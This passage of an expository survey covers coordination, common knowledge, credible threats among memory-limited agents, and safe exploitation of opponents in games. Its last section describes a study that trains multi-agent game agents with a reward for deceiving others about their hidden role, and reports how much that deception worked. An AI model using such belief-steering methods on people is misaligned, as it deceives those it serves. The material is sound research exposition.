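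They then simulated an agent that took the other shopkeeper's place. It assumed its human partner followed the matched p-belief model, and it chose the action with the highest expected payoff. The payoffs were 1 for joint success, 0 for joining in alone and p* for working alone, so a higher p* made cooperation riskier. A simpler agent, which joined in whenever it knew the price was high, did well only when the risk was low. Another, which joined in only if its partner also knew the price, did well when the risk was high. The agent with the model did well in both cases.

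When the risk was very high, though, the agent with the model earned less than it would have by always working alone. This is probably because of the loudspeaker condition, where the model predicts that everyone joins in after an announcement, so the agent joins in too, however risky it is. Only about 85 percent of people actually did. If p* is 0.85, joining in and working alone earn the same on average. At 0.9, joining in earns 0.85 on average, less than the 0.9 from working alone. An agent that used the observed rate instead of the model's prediction would have avoided this mistake.

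The original game was risky enough that the participants faced the same problem. With a partner who joins in 85 percent of the time, making hot dogs earns an average of 0.94, less than the certain payoff of 1 for working alone. On these rounded figures, even people who heard the loudspeaker would have done better alone.

The simulation used the same human data that the model was fitted to. It also assumed that people would join in at the same rate at every level of risk. The experiments gave some support for this, because changing the payoffs had not changed how people behaved, but the simulation covered a wider range of payoffs than the experiments did.

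### How people recognise a public event

The loudspeaker had a large effect even though nobody can think through an endless list of beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, argue that people combine a limited ability to track who knows what with a sense that some events are public. If two neighbours are talking in a garden when a car crashes in front of them, each can see that the other has seen it. From this, either can work out as many further levels of who knows what as they need.

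In their first study, 60 people read such stories and rated how certain they were that one neighbour held various beliefs. When the crash was public, the average rating was 87.7 out of 100 for the belief that it had happened. It fell only to 76.2 for a belief with two levels of "she knows that I know" and to 72.5 for one with six. The researchers also asked whether a belief with 18 levels, which nobody could follow, would be justified. In the second study, which used animated videos, 89.5 percent of 57 people said yes when the event was public, but only 17.5 percent did when the two characters had each seen it without seeing each other.

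Those 17.5 percent treated a few levels of knowledge, or none, as common knowledge, an error that De Freitas and colleagues call recursion extrapolation. In the opposite error, recursion collapse, someone loses track of the levels. Two of the three researchers made the first error while designing the study, and the third noticed it.

This helps to explain why people distinguished shared from common knowledge in the hot dog game but not in the game of Bolander and colleagues. Thomas and colleagues told each participant exactly what the other shopkeeper did not know, whereas Bolander's players had to work it out. In most real groups nobody explains who has missed what, so if an AI system sends each member a separate message, some of them will probably overestimate what the others know. This error is less likely if everyone can see that everyone else has received the message.

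People can often coordinate without common knowledge. In *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment* (Külpmann and Khantadze, 2016), about 76 percent of players chose the option that was best for both. Another 9 percent failed to do so because of what they believed their partner would do, and 9 percent because of their beliefs about their partner's beliefs.

### Treating a subgroup as one agent

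A modeller can avoid many nested chains by treating people who work closely together as a single agent with a joint plan. If three of the five carriers hold the back of the table and move together, the front pair can ask what the back group will do. With two teams instead of five individuals, reasoning to a depth of three takes one chain instead of 64.

Michael Shum, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues developed this idea in *Theory of Minds* (2019). Their method describes a group with two operations, which can be nested. One finds the best joint plan for a team, as if a single mind controlled all its members. The other finds a team's best response to what the rest of the group will do. An observer who does not know who is on which team starts with several possible team structures, predicts how people would move under each, and gives more weight to those that better match how people actually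 move.

The researchers tested the method in simulated hunting games on a grid, where players could chase large prey together or small prey alone. The method identified who was cooperating with whom from a few moves, and its inferences closely matched the judgements of people who watched the same games.

This method saves some work but adds some too. Five people can be divided into teams in 52 ways, even before accounting for how the teams respond to each other. Planning jointly for three people with nine options each means considering 729 combinations per step. The method is most useful when the modeller already has a good idea of who belongs together.

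To follow a joint plan, the members of a group also need to share the relevant information. According to *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, people can reason as "we" only from their common ground, which does not include what one of them knows privately. If A has privately found out that B is from New Zealand, A can conclude that B knows who the country's prime minister is, but B cannot know that A has concluded this. Similarly, if one of the three carriers at the back missed the instruction to turn, the team's best plan is a poor predictor of how the back of the table will move.

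### Working out who is doing what

Members of a group can also divide a task into parts. In *Too Many Cooks* (2021), Sarah Wu, Rose Wang and colleagues describe a method called Bayesian Delegation for agents that cannot talk to each other. Each agent considers the possible ways of assigning subtasks, such as chopping a tomato or fetching a plate, and updates its beliefs as it watches the others:

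P(assignment | actions) ∝ P(assignment) · Π P(action | situation, assignment)

Suppose a cook is equally likely to be heading for the tomato or the plates. She takes a step that she would take with probability 0.8 if she wanted the tomato and 0.3 if she wanted a plate. The chance that she wants the tomato rises from 50 to 73 percent (0.8/1.1). Another cook can then leave the tomato to her and fetch the plates, without working out what she believes about everyone else in the kitchen.

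Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulated kitchens inspired by Overcooked, with teams of two and three agents. Their agents outperformed the alternatives when working with copies of themselves, and also coordinated well with other types of agent they had not worked with before. In a separate experiment, people watched the cooks and judged what each was trying to do, and the method's inferences were similar to theirs.

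All the agents in these kitchens could see the whole kitchen and knew the recipe. In a real group, a cook who does not know that the soup needs tomatoes will not fetch them, and a watching agent might conclude that she has chosen another subtask. The method would need separate estimates of what each cook knows and can do, which would bring back part of the complexity it was designed to avoid.

### Few trials with groups of people

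In both projects, people judged the behaviour of simulated groups but did not work in a team with the AI. As of late 2026, there seem to be few, if any, published trials in which an AI models the individual members of a human group and coordinates with all of them. Most recent experiments pair one person with one AI.

An AI's model of its partner can fail to help even when the partner is just one person. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (2025), Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez had people play a medic or a firefighter who chose one of two rooms to search, while an AI played the other role. Among the 194 people in the analysis, teams scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the AI predicted the person's choice, and 0.65 when it ignored the person's choices.

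The first AI's standard model of its partner matched people's choices at most 65 percent of the time. Fitting the model to each person separately after the experiment raised this to 80 percent. An AI in a group of five has to make four such predictions. If its errors are independent, it gets all four right 18 percent of the time with the standard model and 41 percent with the fitted ones.

### Why the average member misleads

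Replacing four separate models with one model of the average member is a mistake when one person's failure ruins the result.

Suppose the five carriers have to lift the table at the same moment. Four of them need 0.3 seconds to get ready after a signal and the fifth needs 1.3 seconds, so the average is 0.5 seconds. If the robot relies on this average and lifts half a second after giving the signal, the lift fails every time because the fifth carrier isn't ready.

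The average can also lead a modeller to choose the wrong plan. Suppose the carriers can swing the table through the door or take it straight through, and each carrier succeeds or fails independently. If they swing it, four of them always do their part correctly and the fifth does so half the time. If they go straight, each succeeds 88 percent of the time.

| Plan | Average success per member | Group success predicted from the average | Actual group success |
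|---|---|---|---|
| Swing | 90% | 59% | 50% |
| Straight | 88% | 53% | 53% |

Going straight is better, although the swing looks better when judged by the average success rate. When members succeed or fail independently, a model of the average member overestimates any group whose members differ, because for a given average the group is most likely to succeed if everyone is equally reliable. The average also doesn't show which member to help. If a tap on the shoulder at the right moment raises the fifth carrier's success rate to 90 percent, the swing works 90 percent of the time, while helping any of the other four makes no difference.

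Economists study a related problem in weak-link games, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest choice anyone makes. *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) reports an experiment in which players chose the best joint option more often when advised to, regardless of how much they knew about whether others had received the advice. But they played in pairs, and a larger group has more people who might ignore the advice.

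For tasks like these, a modeller also needs to know whether members tend to fail together. If each of the five carriers has a 90 percent chance of hearing a signal, and they miss it independently, all five hear it 59 percent of the time. If they miss it only when a passing truck drowns it out for all of them, all five hear it 90 percent of the time.

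## Which threats a limited agent can make, carry out and understand

The five carriers all wanted to get the table through the door. Suppose the back carrier also wants a larger share of the pay. Halfway up a staircase, she says she will let go of her end unless the front carrier agrees. The front carrier now has to predict what she would do after a refusal, which depends on what she can do as well as what she wants.

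Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who complies. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) focuses on why such pledges are hard to believe. People who make a threat would usually prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. If the back carrier threatens to let go of the table and then does so, she loses her own pay too. Promises have the same weakness, because once the table is upstairs, the front carrier would prefer to keep the promised money. A threat or promise is credible if the other side has reason to expect the speaker to carry it out.

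Suppose disobeying a threat gains the target g and the punishment costs the target L. The target does better by complying if

(a − b) · L > g

where a is the probability of punishment after disobeying and b is the probability of the same harm after complying. Discussions of credibility usually concentrate on a, but b matters just as much, since someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. The formula also leaves out what the punishment costs the threatener. A threat can work even if it would hurt the threatener more than the target, and Slantchev's notes set out to disprove the common belief that it cannot.

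### Three abilities behind a threat

For a deliberate threat to work, the threatener has to think of the punishment and be able to carry it out, and the target has to understand it. A limit can remove any one of these abilities and leave the others intact.

A chess beginner who cannot find a checkmate in four moves cannot threaten it unless a friend shows her the moves. A player who has found the checkmate may not have enough time left on the clock to play it. An opponent who does not see the checkmate coming will not change plans to avoid it, even if the other player can deliver it.

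The target of a threat must also be able to comply. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat of mutual destruction will not deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it or too weak to control the people he represents. If the customer decides how the carriers divide their pay, the front carrier may understand the threat and still have nothing to offer.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

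In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Suppose they play ten rounds and both know that the tenth is the last. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses these payoffs to explain what happens if both players can reason without limit. In round 10, defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, and nobody can retaliate afterwards, so both defect. A threat to defect in round 10 therefore cannot deter defection in round 9, because the other player will defect in round 10 anyway (in the formula, a and b are both 1). So both defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning leads back to round 1. Each ends up with 10 points, although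 cooperating throughout would have given each 30. Aaronson points out that people in experiments do not play like this.

Now suppose each player has to choose a finite automaton to play the game. In each state, the automaton plays one action, and the other player's action determines the next state. An automaton that cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the game, needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

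No machine with between 2 and 9 states can cooperate with a steady cooperator for nine rounds and then defect in the tenth. The opponent makes the same move every round, so each of the machine's states always leads to the same next state. With at most nine states, the machine must be in a state in round 10 that it has already been in. It cooperated in that state before, so it cooperates again.

Against a machine that cooperates until betrayed, a player who first defects in round t earns 3 points in each of the earlier rounds, 4 in round t and 1 in each round after that:

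3(t − 1) + 4 + (10 − t) = 2t + 11

| First defection | Total points |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 13 |
| Round 5 | 21 |
| Round 8 | 27 |
| Round 9 | 29 |
| Never | 30 |
| Round 10 (needs at least ten states) | 31 |

Defecting in round 9 gains 1 point and loses 2 in the next round, and defecting earlier loses more. Defecting only in the last round would be profitable, but no machine of this size can do it. Two machines that cooperate until betrayed are therefore in equilibrium, and each earns 30 points. Constant defection by both is also an equilibrium, so the limit makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

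In this game, a limit on memory makes a threat effective. A player who has cooperated for nine rounds can now count on cooperation in the tenth, so they have something to lose by defecting early. In the formula, a = 1, b = 0, L = 2 and g = 1, so complying is better.

A limit on the target's planning can have the opposite effect. A player who looks only one round ahead defects, because defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3, and the punishment comes too late to be considered. A player who looks two rounds ahead can see that defecting now brings 4 + 1 = 5 points, while cooperating brings at least 3 + 3 = 6. The short-sighted player defects throughout and earns 13 points, while the partner who punishes the betrayal gets 9.

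### Larger machines and longer games

Preventing a last-round betrayal by making the machines too small to count to ten seems rather artificial, since any person can do that. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that the limit can be much looser. His survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states the result for a game of T rounds and any positive whole number k. If T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 4, if 10,000 rounds are enough, machines with between 10 and 10^16 states could average at least 2.75 points per round.

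The larger of these machines have far more states than they need to count to 10,000. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, explains that the players use up their states by starting with a long string of actions, which he calls "a password to heaven". A machine that stores the whole password has too few states left to detect the point near the end when betrayal would benefit it.

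This equilibrium is fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that a pattern complicated enough to use up a machine's capacity will break down as soon as there is noise. If one player misreads a single action in the password, the other player's machine may treat the next reply as a betrayal. Two people would also need a way to agree on the password in advance.

Limiting the number of states no longer sustains cooperation if the limit is too high. *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports a 1994 result by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that constant defection is the only equilibrium in a game of T rounds if both machines have at least 2^(T − 1) states, which is 512 states for ten rounds. Simple equilibria can break down with far fewer states. In the ten-round game, a machine with ten states can earn 31 points by defecting against a cooperative partner in the last round.

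Sometimes only one player needs to have a limit. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium: Solution Concepts for the 21st Century* (2008) describes a long game in which only one player loses points for using memory. In one equilibrium, that player plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in round 1 and then copying the other player's last action. The other player cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over ten rounds, the tit-for-tat player would earn 27 points before the deduction for memory and the other would earn 31, so both would earn far more than 10.

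### Threats that cost something to keep

A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a player may question whether it is worth keeping. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies this question in a game that never ends, where each player chooses a machine to play for them. Players care most about their average payoff, but if two machines earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states. They can also replace their machine at any time.

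Under these conditions, the players cannot keep cooperating in every round. If both machines cooperate until the other defects, neither ever enters its punishing state. One player can therefore remove that state without losing any points. The other can then defect and earn 4 points in every round.

The players can still take turns. In one round the first player defects and the second cooperates, and in the next they swap roles, so each averages 2 points. A player whose turn it is to defect keeps defecting until the other has cooperated, so a player who refuses to cooperate on their turn is punished immediately. This punishment requires no extra state in the machine, because the defecting state is already used in every cycle. Rubinstein compares unused punishments with institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody exercises them.

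Full cooperation becomes possible again if the players choose their machines once, at the start. In Rubinstein and Dilip Abreu's 1988 version, each machine defects in the first round and starts cooperating only if the other has defected too. The players first show each other that they can punish, then cooperate from then on. This fails in the 1986 version because both players would remove the punishing state after the first round.

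The conclusion that players drop their threats also depends on other details of the model. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) proves that if using memory reduces a player's payoff and players can randomise over machines, the full range of equilibrium payoffs returns. It is therefore unwise to assume that an opponent has given up a punishment just because keeping it takes effort.

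### The folk theorem and the cost of punishing

The folk theorem gives the full range of average payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium when a game repeats without end. Roughly, they can sustain any combination that the game allows and that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves against the worst the others can do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 point per round by defecting, so the two players can sustain an average of 3 each, 2 each, or many unequal divisions.

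Punishment sustains these equilibria. The players follow an agreed sequence of actions, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to the guaranteed minimum from then on. Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma leads to another with probability d. Cooperating with a partner who cooperates until betrayed earns an average total of 3/(1 − d) points. Defecting earns an average total of 4 + d/(1 − d), with 4 points once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when d is at least 1/3.

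In other games, a punishment may hurt the punishers, so the threat may be empty. Theorists therefore often look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which following the plan is a best response after every possible history, including a betrayal. One way to achieve this is to punish for a limited time, so that the punishers can look forward to its end.

How severely one player can punish another also depends on how their limits compare. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average, but two finite machines playing each other eventually repeat themselves. Neyman shows that a large enough machine can learn to predict any opponent below a given size and eventually win every round. To do this, it needs exponentially more states than its opponent. If its size grows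 more slowly than that, the extra memory gives it almost no advantage in the long run. A modest lead in memory therefore doesn't necessarily let an agent make harsher threats.

### Punishing together

With three or more players, the punishers have to coordinate. Suppose a thief will leave a building by one of two exits, and stopping him takes two guards. If each guard tosses a separate coin to choose an exit, both will be at the thief's exit 25 percent of the time. No other way of choosing independently does better against a thief who knows their probabilities. If the guards share one coin toss that the thief cannot see, they stop him half the time.

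Finding good punishments without such a shared secret can be very difficult in larger games. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an endlessly repeated three-player game is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a two-player game played only once. No known method solves that problem efficiently in every case. The folk theorem had raised hopes that repeated games would be easier because they have so many equilibria, but an equilibrium is of little use to players who cannot find the punishments that support it.

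Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but dispute its conclusion. They argue that the difficulty of finding an equilibrium matters partly because real players have limited computation, so the same limit should apply to a player considering breaking the agreement. Borgs and colleagues allowed that player any strategy. Halpern and colleagues restrict everyone to strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They also let players remember earlier rounds.

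With these changes, an efficient method can find an approximate equilibrium. It has three stages:

1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions.
2. If someone deviates, the others use their moves in the game to exchange a secret random number, protected by public-key encryption.
3. They use this number to generate further choices that look random to the deviator, and so coordinate their punishment.

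The two guards could share their coin toss in this way even while the thief watches everything they do, because the thief cannot decode the encrypted messages in time. Punishers can therefore carry out a harsher threat against a target with limited computation, though an opponent with unlimited computation would escape it.

This first solution still involves empty threats, because the other players have to punish forever even if it hurts them. Halpern and colleagues therefore construct a second version, with shorter punishments and regular changes of encryption key. Both versions rely on the standard but unproven assumption that secure public-key encryption exists. I find their reply convincing as an argument about what the hardness result means for limited players, but it isn't evidence that real groups punish this way. Most people could not exchange encryption keys through their moves without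 a computer.

### Do limits narrow the range of threats?

An agent with less memory or less planning ability can devise and carry out fewer punishments alone. It may still be able to make other threats, though, and a modeller who rules them all out may be badly surprised.

One reason is that a limited agent can do harm by mistake. The front carrier may be sure that the back carrier would never drop the table on purpose, but if the back carrier's grip is slipping, every minute they spend arguing on the stairs makes a drop more likely. Schelling discussed threats of this kind, which leave something to chance, and Slantchev lists manipulating risk among the ways of making a commitment credible. Such a threat is much easier to believe than a threat of deliberate self-harm, because the threatener only has to let a dangerous situation continue.

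But mistakes can also weaken a threat. In round 9 of the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment takes away 2 points and defecting gains 1. Suppose a partner punishes 90 percent of defectors and, by mistake, 20 percent of cooperators. Defecting then adds (0.9 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.4 points to a player's expected loss from punishment, so cooperating is still better. If the partner wrongly punishes half of the cooperators, the added loss falls to 0.8 points and defecting is better, even though the partner punishes more often.

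An agent's threats may also be more credible if it cannot reconsider them. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, notes that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make a threat sincerely but change their minds when they have to carry it out. A simple machine that punishes betrayal cannot reconsider. Suppose two players are dividing $100, as in the game from the first section, and one sends a program that can only claim $80. If the other player knows this, their best claim is $20. A cleverer program that could also claim $50 would give the other player a reason to hold out.

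The incapacity helps only if the opponent knows about it before choosing. It is dangerous if both sides have it, because two programs that can only claim $80 get nothing. Schelling's essay on bargaining adds that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is, which gives negotiators a motive to fake a limit.

Schelling observed that being unable to hear or understand a threat can be an advantage in a conflict, because others have no reason to threaten someone who will not respond. But this works only if they recognise the inability in time. The short-sighted player in the prisoner's dilemma ignored the threat and was still punished, scoring 13 instead of 30. Someone who cannot follow threats may also be unable to follow promises, and so miss agreements that would benefit both sides.

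### When to rule out a threat

A modeller is justified in ruling out a threat if there is good evidence that the agent cannot carry out the harmful act in the time available, either deliberately or by accident. The proof for machines with at most nine states is such evidence, because it covers every machine of that size. An agent's inability to think of the punishment is much weaker evidence, since somebody else may supply the plan. The harm the punishment would do to the agent itself is weaker evidence still, because the agent may be unable to stop itself.

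Past behaviour is also a poor guide to whether a partner can punish, since an effective threat is never carried out. Two machines that cooperate until betrayed produce the same ten rounds as two machines that always cooperate. A player who sees this record, concludes that the partner cannot punish, and defects from the start will earn 40 points if the conclusion is right and 13 if it is wrong. Waiting until round 9 to defect is a less risky test, earning 32 points if the partner does not punish and 29 if it does, compared with 30 for continued cooperation. The result comes too late to help much in this game, but it may help in the next one.

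How sure the modeller has to be depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. Suppose a player with a nine-state machine thinks there is a probability r that the opponent can count to ten and will betray in the last round. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points if the opponent can't count to ten and 27 if it can, an average of 30 − 3r. Defecting in round 9 earns 29 either way, so cooperating throughout is better only if r is below one third.

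If a player gives up G points to take a precaution that fully prevents a loss of D points, the precaution is worth skipping only when the probability of the threat is below G/D. In the game, G is 1 and D is 3, so the threshold is 1 in 3. If the player stood to lose 300 points from the last-round betrayal instead, they should take the precaution unless the chance of betrayal was below 1 in 300, and a guess about the opponent's memory would hardly be enough to establish that.

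Precautions can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. If the opponent expects a defection in round 9, it can earn more by defecting in round 8, which gives the first player a reason to defect in round 7. Two players who each overestimate how far the other can count may defect from the start and earn 10 points each, even though neither could have carried out the betrayal in round 10.

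## Using an opponent's limits without being exploited or deceived

In the ten-round game, a player who wrongly assumed that the partner could not punish did worse. Anyone who acts on an opponent's weakness runs a similar risk, because the policy that does best against a weak opponent is rarely safe against a strong one.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the trade-off. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, perhaps because she finds it hard to be random. Always playing paper against her wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points per round. But if she notices and switches to scissors, the player who keeps playing paper loses a point every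 round.

One compromise is to play paper with weight w and the even mix otherwise. This gains 0.25w per round while she keeps to her habit and loses w per round if she switches to scissors. The loss of w is the policy's exploitability, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines as the most that an opponent can win against it beyond the opponent's own equilibrium payoff. If the player believes with probability p that she will keep to her habit, and otherwise expects scissors, the average result is

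w · (1.25p − 1)

which is positive only when p is above 80 percent.

A better compromise is to keep rock at one third and move some weight, ε, from scissors to paper. With ε no larger than one third, this gains 0.5ε against her habit and can lose at most ε, which is twice the gain of the simple mix for the same risk. Keeping rock limits the loss because rock beats the scissors she might switch to. When ε is one third, the player chooses paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which gains 0.167 and risks 0.333. The simple mix with the same risk gains only 0.083.

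Not every game allows this. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses matching pennies as its example. A player who follows a confident prediction with probability λ, and otherwise tosses a fair coin, earns λ if the prediction is right, which is 1 − λ less than with full trust. If the prediction is wrong, the player loses λ, which is 1 + λ less than the 1 a correct prediction would have won. The paper proves that no policy can improve on this trade-off.

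### Preparing for a model that may be wrong

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, describe someone who has a model of an old poker program and is about to play the new version. The programmer has probably changed something, so the player might expect the new version to play 75 percent of hands as before. Their solution, called a restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the player most. The player's policy σ₁ and the free opponent's policy σ₂ then have to satisfy two conditions:

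- σ₁ is a best response to p · σ_model + (1 − p) · σ₂
- σ₂ is a best response to σ₁

At p = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that the free opponent also knows what the player believes, so the method prepares the player for an opponent who understands the plan.

For the opponent who favours rock, the answer changes in two jumps:

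| Probability that the model is right | Restricted Nash response | Gain if she keeps to her habit | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

At 75 percent, the middle policy gains an average of 0.042 points per round if the free opponent plays as well as she can against it, while always playing paper loses 0.063. Below two thirds, the habit gives no advantage, because the free opponent can offset it by playing the other two moves more often.

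Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model of the opponent as any other policy that is no more exploitable. This matters in a game like poker, where nobody could find such a policy by hand.

They first measured how badly ordinary best responses fail in a two-player version of Texas Hold'em. They watched seven poker programs play, usually for 5 million hands each, built a model of each and computed an approximate best response to it. The table gives the results for three of the programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale.

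| Program modelled | Win of the response built for it | Win of a near-equilibrium program | The response's average against all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 36 | −129 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 93 | −142 |
| S1239 | 106 | 70 | 3 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight opponents and lost to none of them. A60 was a failed experiment that played terribly, yet all six responses built for other programs lost to it. Even a small error in the model reduced winnings substantially. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in computing time, but the response built for S1399 won about 30 percent less against S1239 than the response built for S1239 did.

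With restricted Nash responses, Johanson and colleagues could give up a little of the win against the modelled program and become far less exploitable. As a player accepts more risk, its gain rises steeply at first and then levels off. In the rock-paper-scissors table, the first third of a point of risk adds 0.167 to the gain, and the next two thirds add only another 0.083.

The method needs a lot of data, though, and no human opponent will play 5 million hands to provide it. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also warns that the method can fit the model too closely. A later method, the data biased response, sets the probability separately for each situation in the game, so a player can trust the model of an opponent's opening bets without trusting it about rare situations. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* adjusts the response to the player's confidence in the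 model as hands accumulate. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to several opponents by giving each a separate probability.

Testing whether an agent is safe from exploitation requires an opponent trained to beat it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, and checks that it performs well against an equilibrium policy in two small poker games. The agent came close to breaking even in the larger one, which shows competence but not how exploitable it is, because an equilibrium policy does not adapt to its opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses paper breaks even on average against an opponent who picks moves at random, but loses every round to one who always chooses scissors.

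### Staking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted Nash response limits the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked when a player can exploit an opponent and still guarantee the game's value on average. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) explains that Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms depend on gifts, which are mistakes by the opponent that increase the player's payoff even if the player sticks to equilibrium.

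Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, since the even mix earns 0 against every habit, so any attempt to exploit a habit risks losing points. Suppose the rules add a fourth move, a pebble, that loses to the other three. A player using the even mix then wins a point each time the opponent plays a pebble. After three pebbles, the player can stake those 3 points by always playing paper for three rounds, or by playing two thirds paper and one third rock for nine rounds. Even if the opponent answers perfectly, the player at least breaks even on average.

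Lucky wins do not count towards this budget. A player who risks the winnings from every lucky streak but never makes up for the losses from unlucky ones will fall below the guaranteed value in the long run.

In a large game like poker, safety can be guaranteed only approximately. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that even a policy not designed to exploit anyone may be exploitable, because an exact equilibrium is too hard to compute. They therefore consider the traditional standard of safety too strict and propose one they call adaptation safety.

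### Pretending to be weak

Ge and colleagues also describe existing methods as "often vulnerable to modeling errors and deceptive adversaries". An opponent who knows that another player is modelling her can fake a limit while little is at stake, then take advantage once that player relies on it.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, she loses nothing by doing this, because she breaks even whatever she plays while the player watches her and uses the even mix. She can favour rock for a hundred rounds, switch to scissors when the player switches to paper, and win a point each round until the player notices. She may not need much skill to spot the player's switch. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had people play 300 rounds against each other and found strong evidence that they exploited one another's patterns.

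With pebbles, she has to give away points to look weak, so a player who stakes only those points cannot end up behind on average. The same rule protects people from a pool hustler who loses ten games at £5 each and then suggests one game for £200. Someone who never stakes more than the £50 they have won will go home with at least as much as they brought.

Where there are no gifts, the player has to estimate how likely it is that the opponent is pretending. If the player starts with a 10 percent suspicion of faking, a hundred rounds of rock-heavy play should not change that figure, because a faker and a player with a real habit would both play that way. A useful test gives a faker a reason to drop the pretence. If the stakes rise for one round and a faker would take the money half the time, each such round in which the opponent plays as before halves the odds of faking. The suspicion falls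 to 2.7 percent after two tests and 1.4 percent after three.

How low it has to be depends on the stakes. If relying on the weakness gains G when it is real and loses D when it is fake, it pays when the probability of faking is below

G / (G + D)

For a player who always chooses paper, G is 0.25 and D is 1, so the threshold is 20 percent and the original suspicion is acceptable. If the opponent can raise the stakes after switching and make the loss 20 times the gain, the threshold falls to 4.8 percent and the player should run two tests first.

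An opponent who is patiently faking a habit will pass any test that loses her fewer points than she stands to win at the end, so the player also needs a limit on losses. A player who permanently returns to the even mix after losing 5 points can lose only about 5 points to the trick. If the player starts trusting the habit again, the opponent can take another 5.

Waiting for more observations before exploiting an opponent protects less against deception than it seems to. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method that keeps a set of strategies the opponent might be using, and exploits her only after enough observations. The method helped a robot prepare its returns in table tennis against a person. But more observations only show how the opponent has played so far, and an opponent who is faking intends to play differently later.

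### Steering what others believe

Faking a habit in rock-paper-scissors takes little insight into the other player's mind, but in other games a deceiver has to work out what each action will make others believe. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) bases a reward on what an agent's actions make others believe. In the paper's game, four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green soldier cuts wood. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to.

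For every action, the red agent estimates how much that action would raise another player's belief in its true role:

ρ = π_true(a) / Σ_z P(z) · π_z(a)

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a soldier with role z would take action a, and P(z) is the probability the other player gives to the agent having that role. The agent receives a bonus of −log ρ. Suppose a blue soldier thinks the agent is equally likely to be red or blue. If a red soldier would shoot with probability 0.6 and a blue one with probability 0.2, shooting gives ρ = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The blue soldier's belief that the agent is red rises to 75 percent, and the agent receives a penalty. An action with ρ = 0.5 lowers the belief to 25 percent and earns a bonus.

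The deception worked. Blue players who had trained against ordinary red agents gave an average probability of 0.707 to others' true roles, compared with 0.617 for those who had trained against deceptive ones. Counting the soldiers on each team would have given them 0.659, so they were worse informed after watching the deceptive agents than if they had relied on the count alone.

The deceivers gained much less than their victims' confusion suggests, since a false belief helps the deceiver only if it changes what the victim does. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average red score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21. Without the bonus, red agents did not learn to deceive, but green agents gradually did, probably because blue players had started shooting at soldiers who looked green.

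### When the deceiver thinks one level deeper

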